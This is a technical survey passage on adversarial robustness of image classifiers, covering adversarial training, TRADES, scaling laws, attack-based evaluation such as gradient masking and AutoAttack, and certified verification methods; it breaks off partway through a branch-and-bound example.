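Training on one-step examples produced a network that did better on attacked images than on clean ones, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the attack's pattern. A stronger search defeated it completely. The failure still occurs in recent work. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with plain one-step examples kept 74.72% accuracy under attack at a budget of 2/255. At 12/255 this fell to 0%, while clean accuracy was 80.23%. Two modified one-step methods kept 30% and 32% accuracy under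 attack at the larger budget. Researchers keep trying to repair one-step training because it takes much less computation than PGD.

Network size also affected the results. A CIFAR-10 network with layers a tenth as wide reached 43.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack and only 79.4% on clean images. On MNIST, PGD training made the smallest networks give every digit the same label, although ordinary training produced accurate networks of the same size. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory but expected larger networks to improve it. They concluded that secure neural networks were within reach.

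### TRADES

A network can fail on an input in two ways: it may misclassify the clean version, or it may classify that correctly but change its answer under a permitted perturbation. For the PGD-trained network above, these errors come to 12.7% and 41.5%. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave each kind of error its own term in the loss:

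min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in Δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The accuracy term L(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The consistency term compares the network's outputs on the perturbed and clean inputs, without using the correct label. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the consistency term counts. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives this term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

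A two-class example shows how this differs from the min-max loss. The divergence here is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ are the clean probabilities and qᵢ are the perturbed probabilities.

| Image | Probability of the correct class, clean | Same, under the worst perturbation | Min-max loss | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 3.41 |

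The min-max loss depends only on the perturbed image, so it is the same for A, which the model misclassifies even without an attack, and B, which the model misclassifies only when attacked. With β = 6, TRADES puts most of the weight on B.

Zhang and colleagues varied β on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network. At β = 0.1, the network had 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% accuracy under PGD. Raising β to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised accuracy under PGD by only 6.0.

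On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 47.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. Some of this gain came from giving up clean accuracy, which was 84.92% against 87.30%. At β = 1, though, TRADES was more accurate on both clean inputs (88.64%) and attacked ones (49.14%), so the new loss also brought a small improvement without that tradeoff.

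### Overfitting and the need for more images

Better loss functions could not make up for a shortage of data, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Schmidt and colleagues had argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust models need more examples than ordinary ones. This is plausible because a robust model has to classify every point in a ball around each image correctly, which leaves less room for error in placing the decision boundary.

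Rice, Wong and Kolter described a symptom of the shortage of training data, called robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). After a certain point, further adversarial training keeps raising robust accuracy on the training images but lowers it on test images. Stopping early avoids much of this drop but doesn't fix the shortage.

Unlabelled images are one source of data. The consistency term in TRADES doesn't use the label, and the accuracy term can use a guessed label. The trainer first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, uses it to label the rest, and then runs robust training on all of them. Carmon and colleagues showed in 2019 that unlabelled images are useful. An older copy of the leaderboard, on Nicholas Carlini's website under the title *Initial Query*, lists their network with 59.53% robust accuracy and 89.69% clean accuracy.

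Another source of training images is a generative model. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained a small network with 100 million generated images, and it reached 58.50%. A network of the same basic architecture with plain PGD training reached 46.95% in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the generated images may not account for all of the 11.6-point difference.

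*Auto-ART* (2026) lists leaderboard scores for Gowal and colleagues' larger networks. They reached 63.38% with the architecture that Carmon and colleagues had used, and 66.10% with a much deeper and wider one. The same group had already reached 65.87% with that bigger architecture in 2020, so network size accounts for a good part of the rise from 59.53%.

### Scaling laws for robustness

Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 by training on images from a better generator. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used that network as their baseline and asked how much larger networks, better images and more data could improve on it.

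The study trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images. Training used the TRADES loss with ten PGD steps per image. Each update takes about as much computation as running the network forward 27 times, 20 of which are for the PGD steps, compared with 3 in ordinary training. The whole study took more than 230 training runs and over 10²² arithmetic operations.

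They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their seven generator settings ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. For perfect images, their fitted formula for the test loss is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A separate fit converts loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

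accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

Progress is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so halving both terms takes over 350 times as much compute. The constant 0.48 remains however large N and D become, and it corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

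That ceiling assumes perfect images. With images from Bartoldson and colleagues' best generator, the constant rises to about 0.56 and the ceiling falls to roughly 84%. Another formula in the same paper gives a constant of 0.52 for perfect images, which puts the ceiling at about 87%. All these figures extrapolate far beyond any network the team trained, so "near 90%" is better read as a rough estimate than a measured limit.

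The formulas were useful within the tested range. They implied that the 2023 network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its amount of training data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total compute, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best network had 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million samples, drawn largely from 300 million distinct generated images. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

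Training the model took over 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors, even with unlimited perfect data. They concluded that progress would have to come from better algorithms and architectures.

### Images that people also misread

The predicted ceiling might come from a flaw in the formula, or some attacked images might no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later also classified the clean versions.

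People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 is 85.31%.

The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people classifying it chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, about 7% of the full test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, often because the perturbation had added features of another animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate of human accuracy to 96.46%.

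A change of 8/255 can alter the correct label of some CIFAR-10 images, although researchers usually assume it never does. This probably happens less often with attacks on ordinary networks than with attacks on robust ones. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had very little time to look, and other work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily.

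The match between the two 90% figures does not establish that 90% is the highest achievable score. Three people from the team that built the network are a small and unusual sample, as the paper acknowledges. They also misread some of the clean images, so the perturbations did not cause all of their 10% error. The perturbed images came from attacks on one particular network, while the ceiling is supposed to apply even to networks that have not been trained yet. The study does give good evidence that invalid images exist and matter.

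### The record from 2017 to 2026

The table gives the main steps for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 (TRADES used the nearly identical 0.031).

| Year | Work | Main change | Accuracy under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | PGD training | 45.8% | 20-step PGD |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | TRADES loss | 56.61% | 20-step PGD |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | unlabelled images | 59.53% | AutoAttack |
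| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | generated images, larger network | 66.10% | AutoAttack |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | better generated images | 70.69% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | more images, better-matched network size | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | MeanSparse | 75.28% | AutoAttack |

AutoAttack usually finds more errors than PGD alone, so the figures in the first two rows are somewhat too high and the true rise is probably larger than the 29.5 points shown. About two-thirds of the rise came in the first four years. The top network, from Amini and colleagues, scores 1.6 points higher than the best one from Bartoldson and colleagues, which has the same architecture.

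It still ranked first in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, which included no CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench newer than 2024. The absence of newer models may reflect fading interest in the leaderboard as much as a lack of progress. But Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that networks remained nowhere near as robust as human vision.

For 30 ImageNet models, Bunzel reports an average robust accuracy of 46.69% at 4/255 and an average clean accuracy of 73.12%. The top robust accuracy is less certain, because the chart caption that lists it as 64% also lists 64% as the maximum for CIFAR-10, where the paper's text reports 75.28%.

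## Testing robustness by attack

An attack on a model is a search for a perturbation that makes it give a wrong answer. A successful search proves that the model can fail, because anyone can feed it the altered image and see the wrong answer, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no such perturbation exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none.

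Most of the robust accuracies given so far are therefore empirical robust accuracies, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so a better attack can lower it.

Testing with random noise is much simpler than attacking a system, but it can miss harmful perturbations when they are rare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

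### Combining several attacks

Suppose a model classifies 9,300 of 10,000 clean images correctly. Attack A makes it misclassify 2,000 of those 9,300, and attack B makes it misclassify 2,600. Some images are in both groups, so the two attacks together cause errors on a total of 2,900 images.

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| wrong without any attack | 700 |
| broken by A only | 300 |
| broken by B only | 900 |
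| broken by both | 1,700 |
| correct throughout | 6,400 |

Taken alone, A gives an empirical robust accuracy of 73% and B gives 67%. The figure to report is 64%, because an attacker is free to use whichever attack works on the image in front of her. If cₐ(x) is 1 when the model is still right about image x after attack a, and 0 otherwise, then

empirical robust accuracy = average over x of [ min over a of cₐ(x) ]

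Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count over the result of the single best attack, though they add that the two often differ little in practice.

Upper bounds on robust accuracy can't prove which of two models is more robust. If the attacks leave one model at 64% accuracy and another at 60%, a better attack might reduce the first to 50% and leave the second at 60%. Anyone who ranks models by empirical robust accuracy is assuming that the attacks come about equally close to each model's true robust accuracy, and for some defences this assumption has been badly wrong.

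### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest of 64 brightness levels before passing the image to the network. Rounding usually removes a very small change in a pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a budget of 8/255 still lets an attacker move every pixel by about two levels, and the network behind the rounding step may be as easy to fool as before.

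Masking can also arise by accident, as it did with the large logits of defensive distillation. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a later case. A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues had 81.30% accuracy on clean inputs and 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy fell to 41.16% under the same kind of attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits.

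Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking. Each is a result that should not occur if the search is working properly.

| What the tester sees | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| a one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack | the longer search should find at least as much |
| a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack | the white-box attacker knows everything the other one does, and more |
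| random sampling finds harmful perturbations that the gradient search missed | following the gradient should beat chance |
| a larger budget does not raise the success rate | the larger perturbation set contains the smaller one |
| an attack with no limit on size still fails on some images | it could simply swap in a picture of something else |

A defence called k-winners-take-all shows the second sign. In each layer it keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can change which outputs are kept and make the scores change abruptly. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's tests, their best gradient attack left it at 32.34%, while an attack that uses no gradients left it at 20.44%.

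A model can pass all five checks and still have the problem they test for. Carlini and colleagues note that models with random outputs can defeat gradient-free attacks too, and when they do, comparing black-box and white-box attacks is uninformative.

### Defences that only obstructed the search

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed resistance to white-box attackers without a proof. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The researchers' attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets used in the defences' original papers.

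"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) traced gradient masking to three sources. Some defences contained steps without a usable gradient, such as rounding. Others made random choices, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. A third group ran a long computation on each image before classifying it, and the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit as it passed back through the steps. In each case the attackers could estimate a good enough gradient by other means, such as averaging over many random runs.

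The defences in this table were tested on different datasets and budgets, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Defence | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| encoding each pixel as a row of on/off digits, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves each image toward a more typical one | 46% | 9% |
| random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |

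The pixel encoding's own paper contained a sign that its white-box attack was weak. That attack left the network at 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples made on a different model reduced it to 67%. The corrected figure of 30% is well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for plain adversarial training at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. A likely reason is that the developers trained the network only against their own weak attack.

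The developers of random resizing had considered an attack that covers more of the random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging over a sample of those choices was enough for the attack to succeed. Athalye and colleagues argue that the time an attack takes does not measure robustness anyway, so a model whose adversarial examples take ten seconds to find is no more robust than one whose examples take one second.

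The two defences that kept their claimed accuracy were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it. The variant's developers had already tested it with a strong attack and therefore claimed only 16% accuracy, against perturbations limited to about half the usual size.

### Adaptive attacks

After these results, the standard test became the adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of how the finished defence works. Existing attacks are not enough because they were tuned on earlier models and may fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining weak defences helps, and found that the combinations were not significantly harder for an adaptive attacker to defeat than their parts.

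Under the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, developers testing a defence should first state a threat model that assumes the attacker knows the defence. They may keep a secret only if they can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the model. Random numbers generated anew for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

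Much of the rest consists of checks on the attack itself. Doubling the number of steps should not increase its success. With no limit on the perturbation, it should succeed on every image. Testers should also plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, which makes many errors easy to see. For example, if accuracy is still above chance at a budget large enough to turn any image grey, something is wrong with the attack.

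Carlini and colleagues warned against treating their checklist as proof that a defence works. They expected some useless defences to satisfy every item, and noted that some of the strongest, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, did not. They put more weight on the tester's attitude, arguing that someone who has spent months building a defence must then try as hard as possible to break it. They also asked for outside re-evaluation, and estimated that only one paper re-examined old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

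Testing practice did improve. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a model with no defence. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

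Almost all thirteen papers included an adaptive evaluation, but these evaluations often reused an attack that had broken another defence, without enough thought about the new one. Another common fault was choosing a loss function that did not track the attack's success, so even maximising the loss perfectly could produce a perturbation that failed to fool the model.

Cross-entropy can have this fault when there are three or more classes. Suppose an attacker can reach only two points:

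| Point | Probability of the correct class | Probabilities of the other two | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.34 | 0.33, 0.33 | 1.08 | right |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.60, 0.00 | 0.92 | wrong |

A search for the perturbed input with the highest cross-entropy can end at one the model still classifies correctly, even though another allowed input with lower cross-entropy would fool it. The model is then counted as having withstood the attack. Maximizing the highest incorrect-class logit minus the correct-class logit avoids this problem, because that difference is positive exactly when the model's answer is wrong.

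Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but this is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, though they did so before knowing which ones they could break. The result shows that peer review and a section headed "adaptive attacks" were not enough to make a claim reliable. The attacks needed no new techniques, only a closer reading of each defence. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

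### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein proposed an automatic test a month later. They did not claim that it replaces adaptive attacks, only that it should be the minimum for any new defence. AutoAttack runs four searches on each image and counts the image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss
- the same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores
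- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, aimed at the same number of classes
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that sees only the model's scores and may query it 5,000 times

The results of ordinary PGD depend heavily on the step size, which the tester has to choose. AutoAttack's version starts with a step of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and checks the loss after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of its 100 steps. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. This adapts the shift from exploring to refining to the model being tested.

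The new loss deals with the scale of the logits. In its basic form it is

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. If a defence multiplies all its logits by 100, its answers stay the same, and so does this loss because the factor cancels. But the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, as it did under defensive distillation.

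Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings for every model, dataset and norm. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 models with deterministic outputs, and came within 0.03 percentage points of the published figure for the other. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those.

| Model | Dataset | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
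|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | CIFAR-10 | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Zhang and Xu | CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | MNIST | 64.25% | 0.00% |

Zhang and Xu's network had the best published robustness figure of the CIFAR-10 models in this table, but it ranked below the 2017 network when tested with AutoAttack. The first three models lost only about three points each, which suggests that their developers' own tests were reasonably sound.

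The variety of the four attacks matters more than the strength of any one of them. On the model where it did worst, the cross-entropy search left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. Measured the same way, the gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and less than 12 for the search with the new loss.

Some developers still test their defences with weaker attacks. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, cite AutoAttack's results but evaluate their own defence with the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. All three attacks need gradients, so none provides a black-box check for gradient masking. Their best MNIST model keeps about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, which they rightly call an empirical result. By comparison, the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues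 keeps 88.50% under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 0.3.

### What RobustBench ranks and what it leaves out

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its common test. By 2022 it listed more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and gave each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. An adaptive attack that succeeds where AutoAttack fails can therefore correct a model's record by lowering the second figure.

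Croce and colleagues exclude from their leaderboard models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices when they classify, and models that run their own optimisation on each input. These categories are close to the three sources of masking that Athalye and colleagues described. The exclusions make the leaderboard more trustworthy because they remove most of the designs on which a standard attack is likely to fail even if the model is not robust. But the leaderboard therefore provides little evidence about such designs, some of which might be robust.

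### One budget or the whole curve

RobustBench ranks models at a single perturbation budget, although the 2019 guidelines recommended reporting the whole curve of accuracy against budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) measured how much a single-budget ranking leaves out. It used minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation of each image that causes an error and so give the whole curve in one run.

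Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from a pool of such attacks, choosing the combination that gave the most improvement for a fixed amount of computation. They built the ensembles using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. At the standard budgets, their largest ensemble compared with AutoAttack as follows.

| Norm | Models on which it did at least as well as AutoAttack | Average accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
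|---|---|---|
| l1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack seems to be least thorough on models attacked under a norm they were not trained for. None of the 13 models behind the l2 result had l2 training, and on one ImageNet model the new ensemble lowered accuracy from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%. On the study's five CIFAR-10 models with l2 training, one of which was also trained under l1 and l-infinity, the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points.

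The main finding of Scionis and colleagues is that model rankings change with the perturbation budget. When they reran AutoAttack over a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under l2, and all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two under l-infinity.

One way to rank models by their whole curves of accuracy against perturbation budget is to divide the area under each curve by the area for a hypothetical model that, on each image, withstands as large a perturbation as the best real model does. A CIFAR-10 network from Gowal and colleagues had 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at l-infinity 8/255, behind two others at 67.8%. It ranked first by area, scoring 87.7% against their 83.8% and 83.7%, so its curve must be above theirs at some other budgets. The same network ranked in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

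The area score avoids an arbitrary budget, but it counts budgets that may not matter. The curves extend well beyond 8/255, where more of the altered images no longer match their labels. The score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Someone with a particular use in mind can learn more from the curve than from either ranking. Neither the curve nor the rankings would be reliable for a model that masks its gradients, because every attack in the pool uses gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge.

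### When no attack has lowered a score for years

Some scores have barely changed despite repeated attacks. Whether this is evidence of robustness depends partly on how hard people have tried and how varied their attacks were.

The history of adversarial training is the best argument for trusting such a score. Mądry and colleagues released their network in 2017 and invited attacks on it. The 2018 re-evaluation that defeated seven other defences could not overturn its claims, and AutoAttack lowered its score by only three points in 2020. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models with a mostly different set of search methods, and the scores under their largest ensemble of attacks were never more than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's l-infinity figures. Anyone can download these models, and a single successful search would be enough to show that a score is too high. The scores of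 defences that merely obstructed the search have tended to drop quickly and by tens of points.

When many attacks fail to break a model, that is weaker evidence of robustness than their number suggests, because nearly all the strong attacks follow gradients on related losses. Suppose each of ten attacks has an even chance of exposing a hidden weakness. All ten would miss it about once in 1,000 cases if their chances were independent, but half the time if they all failed under the same conditions. Because AutoAttack is fixed and public, developers can also keep whatever changes score well on it, including ones that disrupt its attacks without making the model more robust. A defence's score may also stand because people have stopped attacking the defence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in a position paper on language models, write that the field has moved on to those models while robustness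 to small perturbations remains largely unsolved and many evaluations still lack rigour.

If a deterministic, adversarially trained network with public weights has long survived attacks in the norm it was trained for, its true robust accuracy is probably within a few points of the leaderboard figure. Survival is much weaker evidence for an unusual defence that few people have tried to break. The top CIFAR-10 network has a reported robust accuracy of 75.28%. It gets the other 24.72% of the test images wrong, either as they are or after a permitted change, and no later work can undo that. The 75.28% is less certain because it counts images for which attacks found no error.

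In a few cases, a proof limits how much the attacks could have missed. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose developers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%. A proof shows that the network's robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. The true value is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%, so future attacks can break at most 64 more of the 10,000 test images.

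## Proving robustness by computing bounds through the network

The lower limit of 93.32% for that MNIST network came from certificates. A certificate is a proof that a model is locally robust at one input, meaning that its answer stays the same within a given distance, called the budget. A verifier is an algorithm that tries to find such a proof. The proof does not depend on any attack, so a better attack cannot overturn it.

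A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input at which the answer can change. It is complete if it always settles the question, either with a certificate or with a perturbation that changes the answer. When a sound but incomplete verifier fails, the model may still be robust at that input. With a sound verifier, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, just as empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound:

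certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Mangal and colleagues point out that "certified defence" can mean training a model to have a low provable worst-case loss, measuring certified accuracy on a test set, or checking each input during use and declining to answer when the check fails. All three need a way to compute certificates. Deterministic verifiers prove the claim outright, while probabilistic ones rely on random sampling and leave a small chance of error.

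### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is known. If we fix the signs for all ReLUs, the network becomes linear, and finding the worst perturbation is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But if the inputs to n ReLUs can change sign within the perturbation set, there are up to 2ⁿ sign patterns to check. The collision-avoidance networks in the Reluplex paper have only 300 ReLUs each, which still allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

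Katz and colleagues proved in that paper that deciding whether a harmful perturbation exists is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve many famous problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them. If no harmful perturbation exists, there may be no short proof of that.

One of those famous problems, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test set that turns 100 such puzzles into ReLU networks with inputs between 0 and 1. The translation can work as follows:

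- Each clause gets one hidden unit. For "a or b or not c" it is ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, provided the inputs are 0 or 1.
- The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- Each variable x gets two more units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1). Their difference is zero only when x is 0 or 1, and a second output adds up these differences to rule out values in between.

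If a verifier could quickly determine whether some input gives a first output of 1 and a second output of 0, it would also quickly solve the puzzle.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Many real queries are easier, because most ReLUs keep the same sign throughout a small perturbation set. Still, the original queries on the collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. People therefore run complete verifiers with a time limit and don't count an input as certified if it is still undecided at the limit. The much faster alternative is to give up completeness and compute a bound on the output.

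### Interval bounds

The simplest bounding method is interval bound propagation. It replaces every number in the network with a range that is sure to contain it. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂

Let y be the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so the network is right whenever y is positive. The input is (0.5, 0.5) and the l-infinity budget is 0.1, so x₁ and x₂ can each be anywhere in [0.4, 0.6].

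1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 0.2].
3. The output is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1 and at most 0.3.

A lower bound of −0.1 does not rule out a wrong answer, so the method cannot certify this input. But the network is robust there. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 0.2, so y is at least 0.1. If x₁ < x₂, the same holds with the two units swapped. The computed bound is too low because interval arithmetic treats the hidden units as independent and allows both to be 0.2 at once, although one of them is always zero.

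If the input ranges of a fully connected layer Wx + b have midpoints c and half-widths r, the output ranges have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. This takes little more computation than running the network twice. Opposite signs never cancel in |W|, so the errors can multiply from layer to layer, and the final ranges for a deep network with ordinary training are usually too wide to be useful.

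Better network design can reduce this looseness but not remove it. Mirman and colleagues proved in 2021 that for any network classifying just three points, there is a true robustness claim about those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation keeps track of how the hidden units depend on the inputs. Suppose a ReLU's input z can be anywhere from l to u, with l negative and u positive. Its output then lies between two straight lines:

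αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. This line and the lower lines for α = 0 and α = 1 form a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph.

In the small network, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2. With z = x₁ − x₂, the upper lines give h₁ ≤ 0.5z + 0.1 and h₂ ≤ −0.5z + 0.1. Adding these cancels the z terms and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2. The output is therefore at least 0.1, which is the exact minimum, and the input is certified.

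Wong and Kolter's 2017 method uses this triangle, with a lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, sets α to 0 or 1 for each unit, whichever leaves less space between the lines. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the method remains sound even if the slopes are poorly chosen.

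The triangle can still give a loose bound, depending on how the two units interact. If the first hidden unit becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the second becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with everything else unchanged, both units again have inputs between −0.2 and 0.2. Adding the upper lines now gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.3, which is 0.3 when x₁ = 0.6, so the lower bound on y is exactly 0, while the true minimum is 0.1. No other convex shape for a single ReLU can improve this bound, because the triangle is already the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph over this input range.

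Salman and colleagues called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier" in 2019. They used a great deal of computing time to find the best bounds that any method of this type could give, and these still fell well short of the robustness that attacks suggested. Tighter bounds require considering several units together or splitting the problem into cases.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the perturbation set according to the sign of one ReLU's input and bounds each part separately. Within each part that ReLU is exactly linear, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. If a part's lower bound is positive, that part is verified. If the search finds an input with a negative output, the network is not robust and the search ends. Otherwise the verifier splits the part again.

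For the modified network, we can split on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where it is negative, the second unit is zero and the first is at most 0.2, so y ≥ 0.1 and that half is done. Where it is positive, the linear bound is still 0. Splitting this half on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1 settles it:

- If both units are active, they add up to 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2.
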